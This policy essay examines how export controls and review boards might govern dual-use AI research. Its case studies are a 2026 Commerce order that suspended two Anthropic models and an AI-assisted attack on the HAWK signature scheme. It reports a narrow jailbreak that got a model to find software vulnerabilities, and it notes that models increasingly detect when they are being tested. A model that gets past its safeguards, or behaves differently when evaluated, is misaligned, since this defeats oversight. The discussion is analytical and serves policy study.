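The inspector general's larger concern was the exemption for advanced-chip technology. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send such technology to China, but not to share it with a Chinese employee in the United States. Officials from several departments and the National Security Council had considered the risk and decided that access to foreign talent helped national security more than the exemption was likely to harm it. They relied partly on companies to track which employees saw which technology.

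Scott asked BIS to consider a plan for reducing the risk of leaks, without challenging the exemption. BIS instead asked the public about the exemption. Most commenters supported it, warning that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees and disrupt long-term projects. BIS kept the exemption. The commenters were making predictions and had an interest in the outcome, so their warnings do not show how many workers companies would have lost. But the agencies responsible for the chip controls accepted that the damage could be serious, and AI laboratories would have similar reasons to object to a rule on training methods.

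By 2024 BIS still had no programme to assess whether companies' internal controls worked. It told the auditors that companies vetted employees, limited access and used confidentiality agreements. It eventually accepted a recommendation to do more and promised extra outreach, which can teach companies what the law requires but does not show whether they are complying.

For certain quantum technology, the EAR compromises between exempting everyone and licensing everyone. Section 742.6(a)(10) requires a licence to share the technology with people from China and some other countries, but generally exempts those already in their jobs on September 6, 2024. A similar rule for AI methods would spare current staff and put most of the burden on new recruits. But the government would have to trust existing employees, who may already know the most valuable methods.

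### If the government tried to block publication

BIS wrote the exclusion for published information into its own regulations, so BIS could also narrow that exclusion. It has already done so for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make the frame or receiver of a gun. These can remain under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for AI methods would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraints, government measures that block speech before it is published.

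In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded a court to block a technical magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used unclassified sources, but the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons information from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. A federal district judge in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction. He held that the technical details were comparable to troop movements in wartime, which fall within a very narrow exception to the rule against prior restraints.

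The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then published the article. No appeals court decided whether the injunction or the part of the act it relied on was constitutional. The case is a weak precedent for AI because it produced only one trial judge's temporary order, under a law written for nuclear secrets, and no equivalent law covers training methods.

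Two later cases dealt with export rules directly. In the 1990s the government treated posting encryption source code online as an export and required a licence for it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for him, holding that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on scientific expression because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion without firm deadlines or proper court review.

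The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a district court eventually dismissed the case. The withdrawn opinion is still the clearest judicial criticism of using export licences to control publication, but it is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a licence but would need one for the electronic version. The EAR still contain a version of this distinction. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Because code also makes computers do things, the court said the government could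 regulate those effects under a less demanding standard than the one for censoring ideas. The encryption rules had changed by then, so the court sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new ones, without deciding whether either set was valid.

These cases leave open whether the government could require a licence to publish an AI training method. A paper explaining the method in words would probably get stronger protection than a program that carries it out. The government would find it hard to compare a method for cheaper training to troop movements in wartime, though it would have a better argument if the method directly helped with a biological weapon. All three disputes concerned people who wanted to publish, so the rulings offer much less guidance on a company that wants to share a secret with one foreign employee.

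## Applying export law to weights and hosted models

US officials have tried twice to apply export law to AI models. In January 2025 BIS published a rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but a new administration dropped it before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a private letter to Anthropic, and within hours no customer anywhere could use the company's two best models. The department withdrew its demands after 18 days. No court had ruled on whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export.

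### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS concentrated on weights because a rival can often copy a model's design and code but can't use them without the weights, and training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips. It also feared that after a single leak, a terrorist group could remove the model's safeguards and keep it permanently.

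Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would normally have granted licences to export weights to 18 allies and partners, such as Canada, Japan and Taiwan, and refused them for everywhere else. Companies headquartered in those places or in the United States could have held the weights in most other countries without a licence if they met strict security standards. Nobody could have exported the weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on controlled chips made with American technology, so companies could not have avoided it by moving training abroad.

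BIS left several things alone:

- Developers could publish weights without a licence. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations, and judged that for now the benefits to safety researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. People could also retrain a published model, within limits, without bringing it under the rule.
- Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model needed no licence, since nobody would have a reason to steal them.
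- Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could let their foreign employees work with the weights.
- The rule put no new restrictions on apps and APIs, so customers abroad could go on using even the most advanced models.

As with unpublished methods, a developer would have needed a licence to send secret weights to a company in Brazil but not to publish them. BIS accepted this because it thought the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It promised to keep monitoring the risks.

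Developers had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was rescinding the rule, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, had told enforcement officials to ignore it. The announcement said the rule's burdensome requirements would have stifled innovation and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries it put in a second tier. According to Jenner & Block, seven Republican senators had warned in April that such countries would turn to cheap Chinese technology instead.

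These complaints were mostly about chips and the ranking of countries, so the control on weights was dropped with the rest of the rule before anyone had tested it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a replacement and formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in its regulation on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Why the compute threshold went out of date

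BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It never claimed that its threshold of 10^26 operations measured danger directly. The threshold looked sensible in January 2025 because developers around the world already had models below it, and government experts expected the next generation, above it, to make serious misuse much easier.

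According to Kaplan, most new Claude models fell below the threshold less than two years later, including some that advanced the frontier. The rule would have let Anthropic export the weights of these models to most of the world without a licence.

A fixed compute threshold stops catching models of the same ability as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about an eighth as many by December 2026. If they improve sixfold, it would take about a thirtieth. BIS would have had to cut the threshold at the same rate to keep catching models of the same ability, and each cut would have brought in more developers, many of them abroad and able to train without American help.

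The rule's only automatic adjustment worked in the other direction. Closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt, so every strong open release would have freed more closed models from control. In November 2026, for example, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched June's Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests. BIS would have compared models on a wide range of benchmarks, but if the other results were similar, the licence requirement for Mythos 5's weights would have lasted about five months. Lifting it then is reasonable if the aim is to protect a lead, since little of the lead would remain, but it does nothing to prevent misuse, and there would by then be two dangerous models instead of one.

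Officials would also have had trouble checking whether a model needed a licence. The rule let developers classify their own models, and an inspector who relied on the inflated public estimates for Claude would have demanded licences for models that did not need them.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in the second week of June 2026. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Fable 5 was available for only three days before the government stepped in. A researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

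On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. These letters privately notify a single company that it needs an export licence. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

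Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. Late that evening it turned both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its other models stayed available.

Nothing changed for customers for two weeks. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work.

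On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the model with the reported jailbreak, remained unavailable.

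A third letter, dated June 30, removed the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how Anthropic releases future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on July 1.

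### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the order a misunderstanding. The first letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described the evidence to the company only verbally, and it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

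Anthropic distinguished this kind of narrow jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards in specific circumstances, from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. It had spent weeks testing Fable 5 with the US government, Britain's AISI and private firms, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that someone probably would eventually. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, keep customer data for 30 days, and shut down attacks when it saw them. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

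Axios reported that the administration said Amazon had raised a real problem and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously. According to Baran, reviewers at the National Security Agency shared Amazon's concern.

Kessler defended the decision at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy Departments had not gone through the usual joint review. They take part when a company applies for a licence, but he said nobody had to consult them before sending an is-informed letter.

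Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and the government has published no evaluation that would let an outsider check. Still, the outcome fits Anthropic's account somewhat better. Within 18 days officials restored both models in exchange for promises about monitoring and cooperation. It was never clear how Anthropic had dealt with the original problem, though it may have fixed the flaw privately.

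### Whether a model is "technology"

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the June 12 letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

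The second ground had some factual support, because a model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks would interest any intelligence service. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and the licence requirement applied to all foreigners, whatever their nationality or use of Fable 5. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the section this way.

Both grounds also depend on the model being something that export law covers. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the EAR use the stricter word "required". The letter did not name an item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required for. The EAR's definition lists "models" among its examples, but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, well before anyone had this kind of model in mind.

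BIS could instead classify a model as software. That would fit better in some ways, but it would make the order harder to apply inside the United States. Letting a foreign colleague run a program is not a deemed export, so Anthropic's foreign staff in California would have had a good argument that they could keep using the models.

### Whether hosted access is an export

When a customer in Toronto used Fable 5, they sent a question over the internet and got an answer back, while the weights stayed under Anthropic's control. BIS concluded in advisory opinions on cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that companies have relied widely on those opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

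Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, describes the opposing view, increasingly held by officials, that access to an advanced capability can matter as much as possession of the technology behind it. If a foreigner's access counts as a deemed export, using a model is legally equivalent to learning a controlled secret. But someone who has asked Fable 5 a thousand questions has not learned the secret and still could not build the model, although a company that collects enough answers can use them for distillation.

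A bill already before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the 2018 statute so that BIS could regulate remote access to items under the EAR. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reported that the House had passed it by 369 votes to 22, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill supports that reading but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The bill was also aimed mainly at rented chips. Even if it became law, BIS would still have to show that a hosted model is an item under the EAR before regulating access to it.

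The November 2026 rule on rented chips controls the chips, so BIS does not have to treat the remote computing as an export. This approach would not work for a model that an American company runs on American servers, because nothing is shipped.

A lawsuit by Legion, a maker of litigation software with employees in Canada, might have settled some of this. Legion told the court that Fable 5 was integral to its product. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and, as The Next Web (2026) reported, signalled that it would also seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls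 in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

The government's legal theory therefore survived untested. The same could easily happen again, because an order that lasts a few weeks will usually end before a judge can rule on it. The department's claim that hosted access is an export looks weak on the arguments so far. A judge might defer to officials about how dangerous a model is, but would have less reason to defer about what "export" means.

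BIS does not appear to have issued any general rule or guidance on models between July and early December 2026. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases. He said the current framework was the president's June executive order, which set up a voluntary system for showing models to the government before release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as covering chips and servers. For now, developers have little evidence of when BIS might require a licence for a model beyond three letters to Anthropic.

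### Controlled information in a model's answers

Some of a model's answers may be exports even if using the model is not. The 2009–2014 opinions exempt remote access only when the provider transfers no technology, and an answer explaining how to build a controlled radar component could transfer technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article by researchers associated with the Law Reform Institute, argues that both the EAR and the separate rules for military technology cover such answers. Both sets of rules define controlled information by its content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

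The institute tested the idea with an expert who had classified military items for the State Department. They put plain questions, without jailbreaks, to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers to check them, and the institute kept the categories secret, so the test shows that the problem exists but not how serious it is.

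If a model's answer counts as an export, the article treats the company that runs the model as the exporter, since it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil penalties for export violations do not require intent, so the company could be liable even if a user used deceptive prompts to get the answer. No agency has confirmed this view.

The exclusion for published information would often protect developers when a model's answer repeats what is already on a website. But although models learn largely from public text, they can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending those instructions to one user does not make them public.

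Checking every answer would be close to impossible, because an expert can spend hours deciding whether a single document is controlled, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Refusing all questions in controlled fields would make the model useless for much ordinary engineering, and customers could turn to a Chinese model. The article recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and accept that filters will sometimes fail. That seems sensible, and it would also address misuse better than a nationality test would, because a developer can refuse a dangerous question from anyone.

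The problem is more manageable inside a laboratory. Foreign employees may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, but the employer knows who they are. It can keep logs, limit access and train staff, as universities and defence companies already do with controlled technology.

### How well the June letter worked

The letter led Anthropic to shut its models down within hours, whereas the 2025 rule gave developers four months to prepare and never took practical effect. The letter worked this quickly because Lutnick did not wait for other departments to review the decision, and because Anthropic had kept control of its weights and could cut off every customer at once. No letter could have cut off access to Kimi K3 after Moonshot published its weights in July.

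As an export control, though, the order was too broad. It was meant to keep two models from foreigners, but it also cut off Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies might need ways to check the nationality of everyone who uses their AI tools. With such checks, a developer could obey the next order more precisely, but it would have to collect passports or similar evidence from a huge number of people, including the customers of other companies that build on its API.

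Nationality was also a poor test for the danger officials described. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, it would have complied fully while leaving the flaw open to every US citizen in the country. In effect, the government used export law to recall a product it thought unsafe, probably because it had no law written for that purpose.

Some of the damage was avoidable. The 2025 rule exempted the foreign staff of American companies from the start, but Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks for the same exemption. Once BIS knows which capabilities concern it, it could also publish a temporary control with technical limits that apply to every developer, as Mayer Brown suggests. That would be slower, but other companies could see what was expected of them.

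Nobody has published a figure for the total losses from the shutdown. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and allied governments lost access to cyber tools they had been using. Legion said that every day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. The benefit is even harder to estimate because there is no public evidence that the shutdown prevented an attack.

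The episode also changed how developers deal with the government. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next laboratory cooperate voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies more closely before giving it more money for enforcement. Some observers suspected the administration was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had named the company a supply-chain risk in February. The government had not published its reasons for the order, so Anthropic's competitors could not tell whether they had to worry about their models or only about their relations with the White House.

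## Putting AI results through the three models

Officials designed the life-science, H5N1 and deemed-export procedures for problems other than AI. The table compares the procedures as they stand, while the three cases after it assume that a government has extended each one to AI without changing how it works.

| | Life-science review (2026 policy) | H5N1 review (2011–12) | Deemed-export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
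| What triggers review | A scientist or funding agency flags a proposal that could lead to one of seven dangerous outcomes | Officials or editors notice a worrying manuscript | An employer wants to share controlled technology or source code with a foreign person |
| Who decides | The funding agency, on the advice of a government-wide board | The authors and journals, on the advice of the NSABB | BIS, after consulting the Defense, Energy and State Departments |
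| Stage | Before the work starts, with yearly checks | After the work, before publication | Before anyone shares the unpublished information |
| Power | Refuse or withdraw federal money | Recommend cuts; the Dutch government could also block one of the papers | Refuse a licence, with prison for those who ignore the refusal |
| What is exempt | Privately funded work (from the ban); most work done entirely on computers | Anything that authors post without asking | Published information, fundamental research, US permanent residents |
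| Where it fails | Scientists have to predict their results | Others already know the results, and nobody has built a system for limited access | A company can escape the rules by publishing, and the control list omits most AI methods |

### A method that cuts training compute threefold

Suppose a private American laboratory finds a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute. At the average pace of recent years, that is a year's progress in methods. Bigger jumps have happened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years' progress. In the worked example on chip controls, year-old methods accounted for about five months of a rival's delay, so a leak of this one method could eliminate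 those five months.

Life-science review starts with a grant application, and the laboratory has not made one. Even if Congress extended the review requirement to private companies, the lead researcher would have to say in advance whether the project could be dangerous. At that stage, a project that will save two-thirds of the compute looks much like one that will save nothing. Reducing training compute also helps every use of AI, harmful or not, so reviewers would have no particular harm to weigh.

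Early experiments can be too small for outsiders to notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would perform that many operations in about four days.

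Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory needs far more compute before it can trust a new method. A review just before the large experiments would cover fewer projects, with better evidence about each. It would come later than life-science review does, when the laboratory already knew roughly how the method worked but not whether it worked well enough at scale to be worth stealing.

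An H5N1-style board reviews only what authors submit, and a laboratory that keeps its method secret submits nothing. Even if the laboratory wanted to publish, the board would have trouble redacting the paper. The public could use the H5N1 papers' conclusion, that the virus might become able to spread between people, without the methods. A paper on cheaper training contains little besides the method, and rivals would learn even from the announcement of a threefold saving that one is possible.

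Of the three models, only deemed-export rules could apply to a company's secret method without a grant application or manuscript. Under current law, though, the company could probably explain the method to a foreign employee without a licence. Even if BIS listed the method, the licence requirement would not cover an American employee who left for a competitor abroad or a rival who found the method independently.

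### The weights of a model with strong hacking ability

Suppose a developer trains a new general-purpose model, and testers find that it can break into company networks on its own. A board reviewing the project before training would have had little evidence of this risk, because, as Scher notes, researchers still cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from what goes into training it. So the board would have had to approve almost every large training run or almost none.

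The life-science policy's duty to stop work and report an unexpected danger within 24 hours fits better. An AI developer could follow the same rule after a worrying test result, while the weights were still on its own machines. The rule would depend on good tests, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

The H5N1 procedure suits this case best, because the product is finished and the open question is who should get it. The board would also have an option the NSABB lacked, because hosting already provides a working system for limited access.

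Speed would be a serious problem. The NSABB spent about five and a half months on the H5N1 papers. Only about five months after Claude Mythos 5, Moonshot released an open-weight model that roughly matched it in AISI's cyber tests. A board as slow as the NSABB might still have been deliberating when those weights came out. It also could only have advised Anthropic, and Moonshot would have had no reason to wait for it.

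Under deemed-export rules, a developer might need a licence to give the weights to a foreign engineer but not to an American one, though either could misuse them. BIS has had no general rule on weights since it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, though the June 2026 letters showed how quickly the government can act against one company. As a closer precedent, Scher points to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, which added "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use items in 2013. A control like that depends on what the software does and applies in many countries at once. But export rules generally exempt whatever is already public, so such a control would probably not stop a developer that wanted to give its weights away.

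### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or program comes from the holder of a secret key. An international team that includes the mathematician Léo Ducas designed it to stay secure even against quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was still considering HAWK and other schemes in May 2026 (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026), and no product relied on HAWK yet. NIST wanted people to look for flaws, and Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged cryptographers on the agency's mailing list to attack the candidates.

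HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in a many-dimensional space. The lattice in HAWK-512, one of the two versions meant for real use, has 1,024 dimensions. HAWK starts from a very simple grid and disguises it. Everyone can see the disguised grid, but only the holder of the secret key knows how to undo the disguise. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would face a problem of at most half the size. That would halve the number of security bits, the usual measure of a key's strength. Nobody had found a way to get such a symmetry in HAWK's current design.

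Claude Mythos Preview found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), the Anthropic researchers who published the attack, describe how it works:

1. The attacker uses the public key to build another lattice. For HAWK-512, it has 512 dimensions, half as many as the original.
2. A shortest vector in that lattice reveals the hidden symmetry. The lattice is close to a plain square grid, so a technique that Ducas had already published can find the vector by searching in only 257 dimensions.
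3. Van Gent and Pulles' method then turns the symmetry into a key that can sign messages.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The researcher supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management.

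The attack cut the expected number of operations needed to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target, from 2^64 to 2^38, or about 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code needs under four hours on a 96-core server. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2^150 to 2^108, which is still far too many to carry out. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, found no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack, only a more thorough use of known tools.

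Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published on July 28. According to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), a security vendor that followed the discussion on NIST's mailing list, another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They said the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive.

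A life-science board would almost certainly have approved this project, since NIST had asked people to attack the scheme. But a 90-day review would have taken 36 times as long as the work. The application would also have been hard to fill in, because the researcher did not know the field well enough to predict the result. The model could not have helped much either. In a parallel project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, Claude's answers at first firmly ruled out any improvement on existing attacks. Claude then sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The improved attack is still impractical, but anyone who had attested beforehand that the project would find nothing would have made an honest mistake.

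An H5N1-style board should ask how soon others could work out the same result, and in this case the answer was very soon. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing. Someone else had used GPT-5.6 to produce a different, weaker attack, in a draft dated July 17. On July 30, two researchers in Bordeaux submitted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026) to a cryptography archive. The paper cuts the search for HAWK-512 from 513 dimensions to 385, about halfway to Anthropic's 257.

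Withholding the attack would therefore have gained weeks at best, and there were no users to protect in the meantime. Even the short silence before July 28 may have wasted some effort. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending two days using AI models to test another claimed attack on HAWK, which other researchers had posted on June 25. He found that one of its assumptions failed. By then, or soon afterwards, HAWK's designers knew the scheme had a more serious problem.

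Export rules would have mattered most in June, when Anthropic sent its unpublished attack to a team that included researchers in the Netherlands. Authors can generally send a manuscript abroad for comment if they intend to publish it, so Anthropic probably needed no licence. If it had agreed to keep the details from the public and the technique had been on the control list, it might have needed a licence to warn the people best placed to act.

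Anthropic's own procedure came from software security, where researchers tell whoever can fix a flaw, allow some time and then publish. That worked well for HAWK because the designers could end the danger by withdrawing it. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a system already in use, but does not answer. NIST's effort to standardise schemes that can withstand quantum computers has taken nearly a decade, so a fix could take far longer than the flaw would stay secret. In that case a system for sharing details with selected people, like the one missing in 2012, would be worth having.

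### Where the analogy with biology is weakest

A reader of the H5N1 papers needed a laboratory, animals and considerable skill to repeat the experiments. Someone who downloads the HAWK code needs only a rented server, and someone who downloads model weights needs only suitable chips. Training methods are closer to biology in this respect, because a large training run is still expensive and hard to hide. So the lack of physical bottlenecks weakens the analogy most for weights and code.

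Some who think the models transfer to AI would put checks at the point where AI work becomes physical. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that biosecurity offers lessons for controlling technologies that could cause severe harm. As a starting point, it recommends that a human explicitly authorise any physical experiment an AI system initiates, any irreversible intervention and any release of an agent that can modify itself. Companies that run laboratory experiments for remote customers could refuse work without that authorisation. This seems practical for AI-designed chemistry or biology, but the HAWK attack could be done entirely on a computer.

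Who funds the research is a bigger problem for the life-science model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) observes that many oversight rules have bound only researchers with government grants and left much of the private sector to voluntary commitments. It treats this as a lesson for designing better rules, along with the vague standards that officials have asked non-experts to apply and the difficulty of appealing review boards' decisions. That is reasonable, since a legislature could bind AI companies directly. But the legislature would still have to replace the grant system, which gives reviewers a ready supply of proposals and lets the government withhold money.

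New laws would not make harm easier to foresee. Biologists have struggled to say what they can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment on one virus, and the harms of a better training method are harder to foresee because it could affect almost anything people do with AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing a model's capabilities, intended uses, safer alternatives and safeguards before research begins, and again as the work goes on. Repeated review reduces the damage from a bad first guess. It should work best for AI tools made for biology, where reviewers know which harms to look for. The paper cites interviews with 130 people in research, government, industry and policy, 74% of whom wanted clearer standards. This shows demand for rules but is little evidence of whether they would work.

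Commercial secrecy reverses the usual conflict between reviewers and researchers. The H5N1 scientists wanted to publish, and reviewers had to decide whether to hold them back. An AI company often wants to keep its best methods secret anyway, so a board that can only recommend secrecy adds little and might give the company a respectable excuse to hide an embarrassing result. A board for AI research would need some way to make companies share what others need, such as evidence that a safeguard does not work.

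### Boards, lists and conference checks

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tries to deal with this conflict. He proposes four levels of disclosure, so that a laboratory could share a sensitive result with some people instead of choosing between everyone and nobody. A committee with an outside reviewer would settle disputes about dangerous information, with a right of appeal and a public log of decisions. The log would make it harder for laboratories to pass off commercial secrecy as caution. The main objection is that joining would be voluntary, and a laboratory that joined would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. Navaie accepts that this is a coordination problem and thinks institutions could help solve it.

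*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes boards that could veto the transfer or deployment of AI research when they saw a credible risk of military use, abusive surveillance or breaches of international law. Researchers could still investigate and publish freely. People from the communities most at risk would have binding votes. Universities could write the veto into contracts, and funders could make it a condition of grants.

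The proposal relies on the claim that ethics review without a veto achieves little, because responsibility is spread across too many people. Sahoo and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which n people handle a piece of research and each has a probability α of coordinating with the rest. The enforceable share of responsibility is then α^(n−1)/n, or about 13% with their default values of six people and a probability of 0.95. With a veto it is 100%, but only because the model assumes that a veto always works. The paper acknowledges that hostile groups could capture the board. A board with no say over publication also could not have blocked the HAWK paper, and a company could bypass the board by publishing a dangerous method.

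Review boards may also have trouble keeping up. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls for institutions to review the dual-use risks of AI systems that carry out research themselves, but warns that human approval could become perfunctory. In Anthropic's work on AES, for example, the model took about a week to find its improved attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At that pace, a board would soon have a long queue unless it approved results it had not checked.

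A list of AI experiments of concern would spare most researchers from review, as the lists of pathogens did in biology. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains one of the more detailed lists. It covers:

- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs;
- ways to spread training across many sites so that it escapes monitoring;
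- better ways to make AI chips;
- better designs for AI chips.

It exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities. The main objection is that the most important entry describes an outcome, so a researcher may not know whether an experiment belongs on the list until the experiment is over. Even then, people could disagree about whether a threefold saving is dramatic.

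Conferences already ask authors some ethical questions before accepting papers. The checklist in *Affective AI Safety* (2026) includes a question about whether the study posed risks to participants and whether a review board approved it. The authors answered that the question did not apply because they had run no human experiments. Such questions protect research participants but do not cover what readers might do with the results.

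It is hard to tell how often conference ethics review has changed or stopped a paper. Navaie's pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, offers some indirect evidence about publishing norms. Nine of the papers discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Ten papers checked by one person cannot give a precise rate, but the result suggests that authors will add a paragraph about risks far more readily than they will arrange an outside check. A company that dislikes a conference's questions can also post its paper elsewhere.

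### The research limits in the draft treaty

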